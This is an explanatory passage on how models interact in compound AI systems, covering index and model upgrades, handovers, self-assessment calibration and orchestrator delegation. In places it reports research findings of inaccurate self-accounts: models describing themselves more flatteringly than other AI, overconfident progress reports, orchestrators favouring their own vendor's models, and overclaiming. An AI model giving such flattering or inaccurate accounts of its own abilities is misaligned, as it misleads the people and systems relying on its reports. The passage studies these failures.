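For pedestrians, the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the new depth model was more accurate. Wu and colleagues suspected that distant pedestrians in the training data, whose point clouds had become noisier, were making it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they left these out, the new depth model helped both detectors. Frustum PointNet got its best score, but Point-RCNN only got back to roughly where it had started, scoring 34.20 against 34.42 with the old depth model and all the training data.

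Whether the new depth model in this experiment is an improvement depends on the test. An engineer who scored the depth models on distant objects would have rejected the new one, and the car detectors would have kept their accuracy. The loss of accuracy on pedestrians is harder to foresee from any test of the depth model alone, because it came from how the detector learned.

### An upgrade on one side of a search system

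Often a component receives outputs it was not set up to handle, even though nobody has retrained any model. Search systems are especially prone to this problem. An *embedding model* turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system stores its documents' vectors in an index, computes a vector for each query and returns the documents with the closest vectors. A common measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The comparison makes sense only if the same model produced both vectors, because each model assigns vectors to meanings differently.

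*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collects 150 incidents, including one in which a company broke that assumption. A scheduled job rebuilt the company's index and silently switched the embedding model from text-embedding-ada-002 to its successor, text-embedding-3-small, while queries still went through the old model. Both models produce vectors of the same length by default, so the format did not reveal the change. Mean similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned its usual number of documents, because it returns the closest ones however far away they are, and a language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text. This went on for nine days, until a user complained and somebody investigated.

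A model can depend on something as small as the scale of the numbers. In another case that Paul and Nandy report, rebuilding an index changed how the system normalised its vectors. About 40% of the top results became irrelevant, answer quality fell from 0.82 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody noticed for eleven days.

In their own test system, Paul and Nandy placed a check between the search and answer steps that requires a mean similarity above 0.62. It would have caught the fall to 0.41. But the right threshold depends on the embedding model, since another model may give good matches lower scores. If a company upgraded both sides correctly, its check could still reject good results.

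Re-encoding a large collection is expensive, so some engineers try to keep the old index and translate the queries. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) trains a small function g on documents that both models have encoded, so that g(new vector) ≈ old vector. Queries encoded by the new model pass through g before they reach the old index. In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that adapter results are usually reported as a share of the new model's performance, when a company needs to know whether the adapter beats the model it already has.

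In one upgrade that Zhao and colleagues tested, the old model placed 83.35% of the relevant documents in its top ten and the new model placed 88.05%. An adapter therefore had to reach 94.7% of the new model's figure to match the old model, and the best of five kinds reached 64%. Among all the model pairs they tested, only one had an adapter that beat the old model, and the margin was negligible. The standard procedure is to encode every document again with the new model, build and validate a second index, and then switch to it. This takes more work than using an adapter, but it delivers the whole gain of 4.7 percentage points because the query model and the index change together.

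### Upgrades that help, and prompts that travel

Wu and colleagues say that improving an upstream model often improves the downstream ones too. One example comes from Verint, whose question-answering system handles about 5.3 million chats a month. The system's language model, Claude 3 Haiku, was about to be withdrawn, and in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose a successor. They say that each such model has to be replaced roughly once a year.

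Although the prompt had been written for Haiku, six of the eleven candidate models gave correct answers more often than Haiku on both test sets, by about 5 to 13 percentage points, with 90% intervals that excluded zero. Nova Micro did worse than Haiku on the company's own test, and two other models showed no clear gain. The remaining two failed at once because they could not reliably produce the XML format that the rest of the system reads. Qwen3-32B had similar trouble until the team added examples of correct output. Casey and colleagues then tried to adapt the prompt to Nova 2 Lite, one of the successful models, by hand and with automatic tools, but no version was clearly better than the original. Some versions raised accuracy on the company's test but also made the model refuse more questions, and the accuracy gain did not carry over to a public test.

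Haiku was a small model from 2024, so it is fairly easy to beat. The result shows that the newer models' improvements outweighed any harm from a mismatch with the prompt, not that the prompt suited them perfectly. An average can also conceal losses on some tasks. *Beyond Learning* (2026) notes that a new version may fail at tasks its predecessor handled reliably even while its benchmark scores rise.

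Prompts that software has tuned for one model should depend more on that model, since tuning keeps whatever wording raises its score. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested 11 models with one another's tuned prompts on judging whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% from each model's baseline, and the models kept the same answer on about 90% of items. The main loss was that the gain from tuning did not carry over to other models.

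In other cases, prompts developed for one model helped another. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), prompting developed for Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro from 72.5% to 80% on a bracket-matching task, though Flash reached 91% with its own prompting. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro did better on chess puzzles with a prompt tuned for another model than with the best prompt tuned for DeepSeek itself.

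One likely reason for the mixed results is that a tuned prompt contains both advice about the task and adjustments to the particular model reading it. *APO-DD* (2026) tuned these somewhat separately for untangling several conversations in one group chat. When prompts tuned for Qwen3.5-9B were moved to Gemma-4-12B, the versions with improved task instructions mostly still beat the starting prompt, while those that changed the layout of the chat mostly did worse than it. This is only one pair of models, and the tuned layouts also contained a few instructions, but the pattern fits the other results.

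*Soft prompts* are the extreme case of such adjustment. They are trained vectors fed directly into a model in place of words. *Don't Start Over* (2026) treats them as incompatible with any replacement model, so someone must train a mapping from the old model's vectors to the new one's, much as with a search index.

### A predecessor's habits

Agents that work for hours or days keep a record of what they have done, and a new model that takes over usually reads it. The new model can pick up its predecessor's habits from that record with no training at all. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, swapped models partway through series of linked tasks in shopping, travel planning and web search. For each measurable habit, such as the number of words in a search query, they computed

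π = (b_swap − b_own) / (b_source − b_own),

where b_own is the new model's usual value, b_source is its predecessor's, and b_swap is the new model's value after reading the predecessor's record. A π of 0 means no change, and 1 means the new model has fully adopted the habit.

After inheriting a record from Qwen3.5-4B, the larger Qwen3.5-27B mentioned budgets and checked its work almost as rarely as the small model did. It averaged 23.7 with the full record and 29.9 with a summary, still below its score when it had done all the tasks itself. The small model scored 28.6 with the large model's full record but only 14.7 with a summary. The pattern persisted when Choi and colleagues compared only runs in which the earlier tasks had the same outcomes. Inherited mistakes therefore don't fully explain it, though this doesn't prove that the habits caused the rest.

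Coding shows a similar asymmetry. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had one model start fixing a software bug and another finish. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger Sol. The table shows how much of the quality gap between the weak and strong models each handover closed, where 0% matches the weak model working alone and 100% matches the strong model working alone.

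| Handover | What the second model received | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak to strong | Edited files and full record | 47% | 36% |
| Weak to strong | Edited files only | 64% | 84% |
| Strong to weak | Edited files and full record | 50% | 79% |
| Strong to weak | Edited files only | 28% | 53% |

A stronger model that took over halfway, with the full record of the weaker model's work, closed less than half the performance gap between the two. A user who calls in the stronger model presumably expects it to perform at its usual level. For the Claude pair, discarding the weaker model's work and restarting with Opus would have been better and cheaper, at $0.90 per task instead of $1.61. For the GPT pair, continuing was cheaper than restarting but solved fewer tasks.

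### Choosing models for the whole chain

If components depend on one another, choosing the best model for each position separately may not produce the best chain, though in some systems it does. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain in which one model finds a numbered problem in a table of 200 and another solves it. A typical problem is "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?", where a true comparison counts as 1, so the answer is 49. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right problem but got the comparison wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Pro could solve the problems but picked the wrong ones from the table. When Claude found the problems and Gemini solved them, every answer was right. Across several kinds of chain, choosing a model for each position raised accuracy by 5% to 70% over using one model throughout.

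Chen and colleagues propose a selection method that improves one position at a time. To prove that it finds the best combination, they assume that the ranking of models for one position doesn't depend on which models fill the others, and that a better model in one position never harms another. Together these assumptions rule out harmful entanglement, and they acknowledge that the assumptions don't always hold.

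Assumptions between models seem to have failed in a system that designs photonic chips, which process light. In *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation*, Sharma, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on a chain that turns a written request into a chip layout, then built a mixed chain from the model with the best score at each stage. The mixed chain completed no more designs than before, and it selected components less well than any single-model chain. In several runs, the model selecting components failed to fit the previous model's output into the required template. Sharma and colleagues blame differences between models in naming and unstated conventions, which don't arise when one model handles every stage.

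Another possible explanation is that a model scored best at selecting components because it had faced easier circuits. Each stage's score came only from designs that had survived the earlier stages, a bias that Sharma and colleagues point out themselves. Still, the contrast with the table problems makes sense. In those problems, only one short question passes between the models, which leaves little room for private conventions, whereas a description of a chip has many fields that two models might fill in differently.

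Good individual scores can also mislead when models revise one another's answers. In *You're Hired* (2026), a team of the models with the best individual scores got 60.2% on *GSM8K*, a set of school mathematics problems, while the best single model got 65.6% alone. The team also scored lower than the best single model on the other two tests. With a different method of combining answers, a team picked by the same rule got 73.9%. A model's value therefore depends on how the system uses it as well as on its partners. *Neural Bandit Based Optimal LLM Selection for a Pipeline of Subtasks* (Atalar, Zhang and Joe-Wong, 2025) describes a system that learns from experience which sequence of models to use, because each output changes the cost and the chance of success at the next step.

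Teo's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, an article for the World Economic Forum, makes an accessible case for testing whole chains. It draws on a master's project at MIT involving a company that MIT's *Rui Yang Teo* describes as a Fortune 100 healthcare firm. Teo and a co-author built agents that resolve errors in suppliers' invoices and ran four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices. The most expensive combination resolved 91% without human help, a budget one resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved 100%.

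The most expensive combination failed on four invoices and the mid-priced one on none. If the two were equally good, all four failures would still fall on the same combination one time in eight, so the ranking is weak evidence that stronger models do worse. Every failure involved spotting duplicate invoices, where, according to Teo, the strongest model hedged over borderline matches. That suggests one model was poorly suited to the task, rather than entanglement between two models.

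In another of Teo's comparisons, the premium reasoning model stayed the same but a cheaper model read the documents. Computation per invoice rose by about 68%, because the reasoning model had to clean up messier text before it could start. Someone looking only at the cheaper reader's price would have missed this increase.

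## How well models judge their own abilities and those of other models

Teo found the best combination of models by running each one on the same 44 invoices. But an orchestrator that assigns work while the system runs has to estimate which model will succeed before any of them has tried. A worker that can decline a job has to make the same estimate about itself. These estimates are interface assumptions, and researchers can test them by comparing them with the results.

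### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model gives itself a 90% chance of success on every task and succeeds on 60% of them. It is overconfident by 30 percentage points, so it has poor *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates. It also has no *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks it will succeed on than to tasks it will fail, because it gives every task the same probability.

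A model can have either of these abilities without the other. Each of the three invented models below succeeds on 60% of its tasks.

| Estimates the model gives | Average estimate | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every task | 90% | 30 points | 0.5 |
| 60% for every task | 60% | none | 0.5 |
| 94% for tasks it will complete, 84% for the rest | 90% | 30 points | 1 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful task had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. If a model gave 95%, 90% and 80% to three tasks it completed, and 90% and 70% to two it failed, the successful task has the higher estimate in four of the six possible pairs, the lower in one, and ties in one, so the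 AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

The third model in the table is as overconfident as the first, but an orchestrator with a record of its past estimates and results could let it keep every task rated above 90%, reassign the rest, and never make a mistake. The second model's estimates are accurate on average, which helps a firm decide how much checking to pay for, but they don't show which tasks to reassign. Past results are enough to correct overconfidence but can't add discrimination, because tasks that received the same estimate will still share one after the correction.

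### Predicting success before and during a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but more capable models were not generally better at this. The Claude models were an exception: the more capable ones were less overconfident and somewhat better at telling the tasks apart. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning for this test because a model could otherwise solve the task privately before giving its estimate.

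A second experiment attached money to the estimates. The models received 512 sequences of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A model that accepted a contract gained a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed, and it could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. Half the contracts, on average, were ones the model could complete. If *s* is the share of those that it accepts, and *f* is the share it accepts of the ones it can't complete, its expected profit per contract is

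½(s − f) dollars.

Accepting everything earns nothing, and so does declining everything. Perfect foresight earns 50 cents.

GPT 4.1 stayed highly overconfident, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth one, and its profit rose although its AUROC did not improve. The formula shows how this can happen. A model that accepts nearly everything has *s* and *f* both close to 1, so it gets no benefit from its discrimination. When it becomes more selective, the same discrimination increases its profit.

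Barkan and colleagues found that all the models' decisions were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility given their own estimates of success, once they allowed for each model's attitude to risk. A model that estimates its chance of success at 80% expects to earn 60 cents from a contract and should accept, but if its real chance is 50%, it will earn nothing on average. By the earlier counterfactual test, the bad contracts were largely failures of assumption, because a model with a correct estimate would have acted on it. But experience alone did not make the estimates accurate, and every model still predicted a success rate above 50% even after failing about half the time.

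In the third experiment, models fixed bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and re-estimated their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which at first improved their discrimination, but it kept rising slowly on tasks they would fail. By the later steps, their AUROC was lower than at the start. Most OpenAI models improved their discrimination as they worked, but only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

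This makes a worker's progress reports a poor basis for deciding whether to let it continue. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar gap on other long tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of attempts succeeded. Estimates at the final step were better calibrated, though still much too high.

The newest models in Barkan and colleagues' experiments were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a later and much stronger model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. In August 2026, the model listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimated its chance of settling each one at 50% or more. The researchers removed 13 that someone had already settled or that had no clear or faithful statement. For the remaining 87, the model's estimates averaged 61.7%, which implies about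 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%.

The model solved nine of the 87 open conjectures, which is impressive, but it forecast its own success very poorly. Its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), was 0.351. Lower is better, and giving every conjecture 50% would have scored 0.25. Its ranking of the conjectures was better, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The AUROC is a rough figure because there were only nine successes, but it suggests that a mathematician could have saved effort by starting with the conjectures the model rated highest.

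The model's overconfidence probably looks worse on this list than it would on randomly chosen problems. The model listed only conjectures it rated at 50% or higher, so problems it had overrated were more likely to be included than problems it had underrated. A worker that accepts jobs based on its own estimates selects them in the same way, so its caller should expect it to have overrated a disproportionate number of the jobs it accepts.

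### The same estimate from a weak model and a strong one

In a chain, simple jobs often go to small models, which are cheaper and faster. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with GLM-5.2, a much larger one, on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. The table shows how far the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate, in percentage points.

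| Model | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

On one task, which involved authentication over a web connection, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none. An orchestrator that switches from Qwen3.5-9B to the larger GLM-5.2 whenever the smaller model's confidence falls below 80% would not have switched on this task.

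The small models were also worse at recognising good finished work. Suvarna and colleagues took 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and had each model pick the one most likely to be right. On TBLite, a random pick would have succeeded 42.0% of the time and a perfect judge 85.0%. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54.2%, Tmax-9B 55.4% and GLM-5.2 64.6%. A firm that lets a small model check its own work before passing it on would therefore miss many failures that a stronger checker could catch.

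This kind of overconfidence would arise if models estimated how hard a task is for AI systems in general rather than for themselves. Weak and strong models would then give similar estimates, and the weak ones would fall further short of them. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, offer some evidence that self-descriptions work this way. They asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Even when the models could see the exact test questions, their predictions correlated at only 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well as asking a model about itself.

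Asking a model about itself did change its answers in one respect, by making them more flattering. Models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour and higher rates of correct answers for themselves than for AI agents in general.

These results cover many kinds of behaviour, but only one of the nine evaluations measured capability. That one was also the least suited to detecting self-knowledge, because the models largely agreed on which subjects were hard. Only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a particular model. A worker choosing which of ten tasks to attempt may need only a general sense of difficulty. That is not enough for choosing between a small worker and a large one, since the task's general difficulty is the same for both.

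Training may help models decide whether to solve a problem or delegate it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), models learned to make this decision from the problem's text. Their decisions followed their own measured success rates, not just the problem's difficulty, and weaker models delegated more. Blandfort and Pawar had less success when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models' predictions improved only for behaviour like that in the records, and the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting. Deciding whether to delegate a task is presumably easier to learn than describing oneself in general, but a developer would still have to retest this ability after each model update.

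### Keeping a question or passing it on

A team of models can be much more accurate if its members know when to pass a question on. Suppose two models each answer half of a set of questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If the first model could tell exactly which questions it would get wrong, it could delegate those to the second and answer the rest itself. The second model would get half of the delegated questions right, for a team score of 75%.

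Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used a game to test how well models judge their own abilities and a teammate's. Each model saw how the teammate had done on earlier questions, then chose whether to answer each new question or delegate it, to maximise the team's score. Because the game measures choices, a model can't do well just by sounding modest. Nearly all the models delegated more when the teammate was stronger. Many also delegated more on questions they had got wrong in an earlier test, but the link was weak. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length, the highest partial correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, out of a maximum of 1.

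Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better partner would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on one set and 8.6 on another. Some models relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on those questions. Others rarely delegated, even to a teammate that had answered every earlier question correctly. OpenAI's models were especially likely to answer for themselves, which Ackerman suspects is a habit from training. Asking such a model for better estimates of its own ability might not change what it does. The models all date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones generally did better.

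### Choosing among eleven models

The delegate game has only one possible teammate, but an orchestrator usually has several and must also pick the right one. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models from seven vendors. Each model took a turn as orchestrator, with the other ten as its peers. The tasks came from three established benchmarks: GAIA, which poses questions that require tools and research; τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop; and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which supplied a set of multi-step function-calling tasks. In total there were 23,375 task instances. An orchestrator could call any peer by name and send it a written subtask, but the peer saw none of the earlier work, so a poor description could leave out information the peer needed.

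The researchers first ran every model on a fifth of the tasks to measure its strengths. A program labelled the steps with seven skills, such as finding information, calculating or keeping track of a long conversation, and recorded how often each model passed tasks involving each skill. Whenever an orchestrator delegated during the remaining tasks, the program identified which skill had dominated the orchestrator's work so far. The peer with the highest pass rate for that skill counted as the best suited.

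The orchestrators worked under five conditions. In the first, they had only the peers' names. In three others, their instructions included a profile of each peer. Depending on the condition, the profile was a set of notes a person had compiled from vendors' claims and public leaderboards, the peer's pass rates from the first stage, or summaries two outside models had written after reading the first-stage runs. In the fifth, the orchestrators were given no profiles but could request any peer's pass rates.

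| What the orchestrator had | Delegations scored | Best-suited peer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Curated claims, preloaded | 227 | 7.5% |
| Summaries by other models, preloaded | 233 | 15.5% |
| Measured statistics, preloaded | 250 | 20.8% |
| Measured statistics, on request | 122 | 29.5% |

A random choice among ten peers would be right about 10% of the time, so the orchestrators' beliefs about the names were only a little better than guessing. The curated claims seem to have made their choices worse. Vendors have an incentive to overclaim, but even an honest score on one test may not carry over to another. The profile of Claude Opus 4.7, for example, cited its vendor's result on a different test of tool use.

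This comparison favored the measured statistics, because the same pass rates determined which peer counted as best. An orchestrator that read them carefully and identified the right skill could have chosen correctly every time, so 29.5% is low. But some of the "wrong" choices may have been reasonable. One of Claude Opus 4.7's pass rates is based on only 11 tasks, so the difference between the best peer and the runner-up will sometimes be due to chance.

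Gao and colleagues conclude that having orchestrators look up information about peers when they need it works better than preloading it. They suggest that looking up a profile encourages a model to compare its options, whereas a preloaded list encourages it to match on names. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table. If each delegation counts as independent, the difference between 20.8% and 29.5% has a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +18 points. Orchestrators that had to request statistics also delegated about half as often, so they may have delegated only in clearer cases. The improvement from 14.2% to 29.5% is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not all come from the statistics, because every condition except the first also included advice on when to delegate. The study also scored only 1,171 delegations, while its delegation rates imply about 3,300.

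Some orchestrators favoured models from their own vendor. GPT-5.5 did so at 3.65 times the rate expected by chance. GPT-5.4, the only other OpenAI model in the pool, received about 19 of GPT-5.5's 52 delegations, when chance would have given it about five. Gemini 3 Flash and both DeepSeek models chose their own vendor at 1.5 to 1.9 times the chance rate, though the figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro rests on only 27 delegations. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google's other model less often than expected by chance. Choosing a model from the same vendor isn't necessarily a mistake, but an orchestrator that does so by default will pass over better workers and may end up with a team that shares its weaknesses.

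### Why better choices barely changed the results

The orchestrators completed about as many tasks whichever information they had, so one could argue that none of this matters much. In every condition, the average score on each benchmark stayed within 2.3 points of the names-only result, and a statistical test across all the tasks found no clear effect.

| Benchmark | Calls per task, names only | Score, names only | Score, statistics on request | Estimated ceiling |
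|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 0.41 | 40.7% | 40.8% | 67.5% |
| τ-bench | 0.02 | 69.5% | 69.4% | 84.8% |
| BFCL | 0.17 | 53.6% | 53.9% | 84.9% |

The orchestrators delegated too rarely for better choices of peer to change these scores much. On GAIA, those that could request statistics made 0.19 calls per task. At that rate, picking the best peer 15 percentage points more often would give about three tasks in a hundred a better-suited peer. Even if all of those tasks went from failure to success, the score would rise by only about three points, and the real effect would surely be smaller. The flat scores therefore don't show how much the choice of peer matters when an orchestrator does delegate.

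Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation would raise scores by 15 to 31 points, the distance to the ceiling in the last column. They assume that the orchestrator hands the whole task to the best peer for its main skill, and that the peer then succeeds as often as it did in the first stage. These assumptions are optimistic because choosing the highest of several uncertain pass rates tends to select models that were lucky in the first stage, and a real handover can lose information. The researchers point out that the ceiling might be higher if an orchestrator could send different steps to different peers, but they did not calculate this.

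Much of the estimated gain also comes from replacing weak models with strong ones. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 17% on GAIA, against an estimated ceiling of 80%. Gemini 3.1 Pro already scored 93% and had almost nothing to gain. A company using the weaker model could get most of the benefit by switching to a stronger orchestrator, without teaching the weaker one anything about other models.

A few results suggest that information can help a model that uses it well. Gemini 3 Flash scored 40.6% on GAIA when given only names and 57.1% when it could request statistics, and it picked the best peer three times as often. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.5 to 6.8 points lower with every kind of information than with none. The researchers ran each combination only once, and these two results are among the more extreme of many, so both may be partly due to chance.

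Some newer models delegate far more often. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started other agents in 89% of its runs, at an average of 4.9 per task. How much a model delegated did not match how much it gained from the software that allowed delegation, and the paper attributes the heavy delegation to the models' preferences. Those preferences differ even within one company's models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that when the instructions neither requested nor forbade delegation, Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Opus 5 in none. Starting extra agents isn't the same as choosing among rival models, but a wrong belief about a worker does more damage when a system delegates more often.

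### Popularity and labels

An orchestrator without good evidence about models' abilities has to choose between them on some other basis. The one Smirnova and colleagues studied was influenced by how many "likes" each model had. For captioning photographs, it chose ViT-GPT2 from five candidates every time. Another candidate, BLIP-Capt-B, was more accurate (0.315 against 0.284) and used slightly less energy, but had only 44 likes.

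The orchestrator also misjudged what the task required. When users wanted it to find objects in a picture, it nearly always called a visual question-answering model as well as the object detector. Accuracy in those cases was 20.1%, compared with 68.2% in the few cases where it called only the detector. The detector-only cases may have been easier, but Smirnova and colleagues think that information got lost when the orchestrator merged the two outputs into one answer. Better statistics about each model would not have prevented this, because the orchestrator made the mistake before it chose a model.

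Whether a predictor is labeled a human or an algorithm can affect a model's choice even when the model has seen evidence of how accurate each one is. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026), eight models rated how far they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with various tasks, and all eight rated the human higher on average. The models then saw ten predictions from each, along with the correct answers, and had to bet on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and each was the better one in half the trials, so an ideal bettor would have chosen the algorithm half the time. The models chose it more often than the human on every task, and about 70% of the time when predicting students' performance. The main results date from mid-2024 and may not hold for current models,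 but they show a problem with asking an orchestrator which workers it trusts, since its answer may be the opposite of what it does.

### Learning about peers from experience

An orchestrator could also learn what its peers can do by using them and recording their results, but it is hard to decide when to stop experimenting. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The model wasn't told these rates, but before each choice it could see how often it had used each peer and how well each had done.

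Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it. Across 30 repetitions, they mostly ended up using the better peer almost every time or almost never. UCB, a standard algorithm, did better. It adds a bonus to each peer's observed success rate, with larger bonuses for peers it has tried less, and picks the peer with the highest total, so it can return to a peer that did badly at first by chance.

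A model that sticks with the worse peer for all 50 rounds gets about five fewer answers right. That risk can't be avoided completely, because even after 25 questions to each, the better peer would be ahead only about three times in four. But the models committed long before they had that much evidence. Telling them to balance trying different peers against using the best one so far did not reliably help in the larger experiments, where it often led to worse results than choosing peers at random. Letting an algorithm similar to UCB choose instead of the language model did work. The algorithm also takes into account how much a peer's answers differ from the model's own.

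An orchestrator that keeps score also has to decide which tasks count as the same kind. Suppose the law firm has two summarisers. One is right on 90% of ordinary contracts but only 30% of shipping contracts, and the other is right on 60% of both. If two-thirds of the contracts are ordinary, the first scores 70% overall, so an orchestrator that keeps one score per model will send it every contract. Sending the shipping contracts to the second would raise the firm's overall success rate to 80%.

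Qiao (2026), in *CADMAS-CTX*, proposes a method that keeps separate scores for different contexts. It sorts tasks by whether they are easy, medium or hard, whether they stand alone or depend on other steps, and whether they need tools. For each agent, skill and context it keeps two numbers, α and β, which start from the agent's own estimate of its ability and then count its successes and failures. The estimated success rate is μ = α/(α + β). The agent's score is

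μ − 0.5σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the estimate and shrinks as evidence accumulates. The agent in charge delegates only if a peer's score beats its own by more than 0.05.

A peer with α = 8 and β = 2 has a μ of 0.80 and a score of 0.74. A peer with α = 78 and β = 22 has a slightly lower μ, 0.78, but a higher score, 0.76, because its record rests on more evidence. The second peer therefore gets the task. In Qiao's tests on GAIA with a team of GPT-4o agents, the method scored 44.2%, compared with 38.1% for a single fixed score per skill. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs, it fixed 31.4%, compared with 22.3% for the fixed score. The models are old, but the reason for separating contexts applies whenever two workers have different strengths.

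CADMAS-CTX lowers an agent's score for uncertainty, which protects the current task, whereas UCB raises it to gather information that will help with later tasks. Whether CADMAS-CTX shuts out newcomers depends on the success rates they report for themselves. Suppose a new agent reports 90% and the system gives that figure the weight of two observations. Its score is then 0.81, higher than that of either tested peer, so it gets the next task. If it fails, its estimated success rate drops to 60%. A newcomer that overstates its ability thus gets a trial, while an equally able one that reports a lower rate may never get any work.

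Both methods also require finding out whether each delegated task succeeded. A program can check this for arithmetic and software bugs, but the law firm has only its own fallible checker. A fluent but wrong summary that gets past the checker counts as a success and makes the summariser more likely to receive the next contract.

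## What gets lost when one model hands work to another

After an orchestrator chooses a worker, it has to explain the job and then use the result. Most designs rely on three interface assumptions, all of which a single ordinary request can break: the worker has the same information as the orchestrator, it will ask if its instructions (the *brief*) are unclear, and the orchestrator can use the result as it stands.

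Suppose a client tells the law firm's orchestrator that it is the supplier in a contract amended in March, and asks how much it could owe for a late delivery. The orchestrator sends a worker the files with the brief "Summarise the limits on liability." The worker finds a limit of $500,000 in the original contract and one of $800,000 in the amendment, but fails to open a scanned annex that sets a separate penalty for lateness. It returns a tidy paragraph giving the limit as $500,000, and the orchestrator passes that figure to the client.

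| Step | What disappears |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator writes the brief | Which party the client is, the fact that the March terms are the current ones, and the question about late delivery |
| The worker reads the files | The contents of the annex |
| The worker writes its summary | The $800,000 limit and the failure to open the annex |

No step raised an error, and the client has no reason to doubt the answer.

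### What the worker starts with

How much a worker knows at the start depends on the system. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary worker in Claude Code starts with a fresh context, while a *fork* inherits everything the main agent has seen. A fork avoids omissions, but it fills the worker's context window and can carry over the main agent's habits.

Many systems therefore let the orchestrator decide what to pass on. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the main agent creates workers as needed and must specify an instruction and a model for each, but including context is optional. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that writes computer-checkable proofs and lets the orchestrator attach background files. These might include a list of statements known to be false, or notes from an agent that searched for useful lemmas, so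 that the next agent needn't repeat the search.

Most of what an orchestrator leaves out is hard to count, but Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, found one omission that a program can detect. They had seven models build AI agents for businesses. An orchestrator interviewed a simulated customer and delegated the programming to a coding agent, which saw only what the orchestrator wrote to it. In three of the seven tasks, the finished agent had to read attached documents, whose contents arrived in a field named "file_data". That name was in the orchestrator's instructions. The researchers counted a *hand-off loss* when the orchestrator never passed the name on and the finished code never used it.

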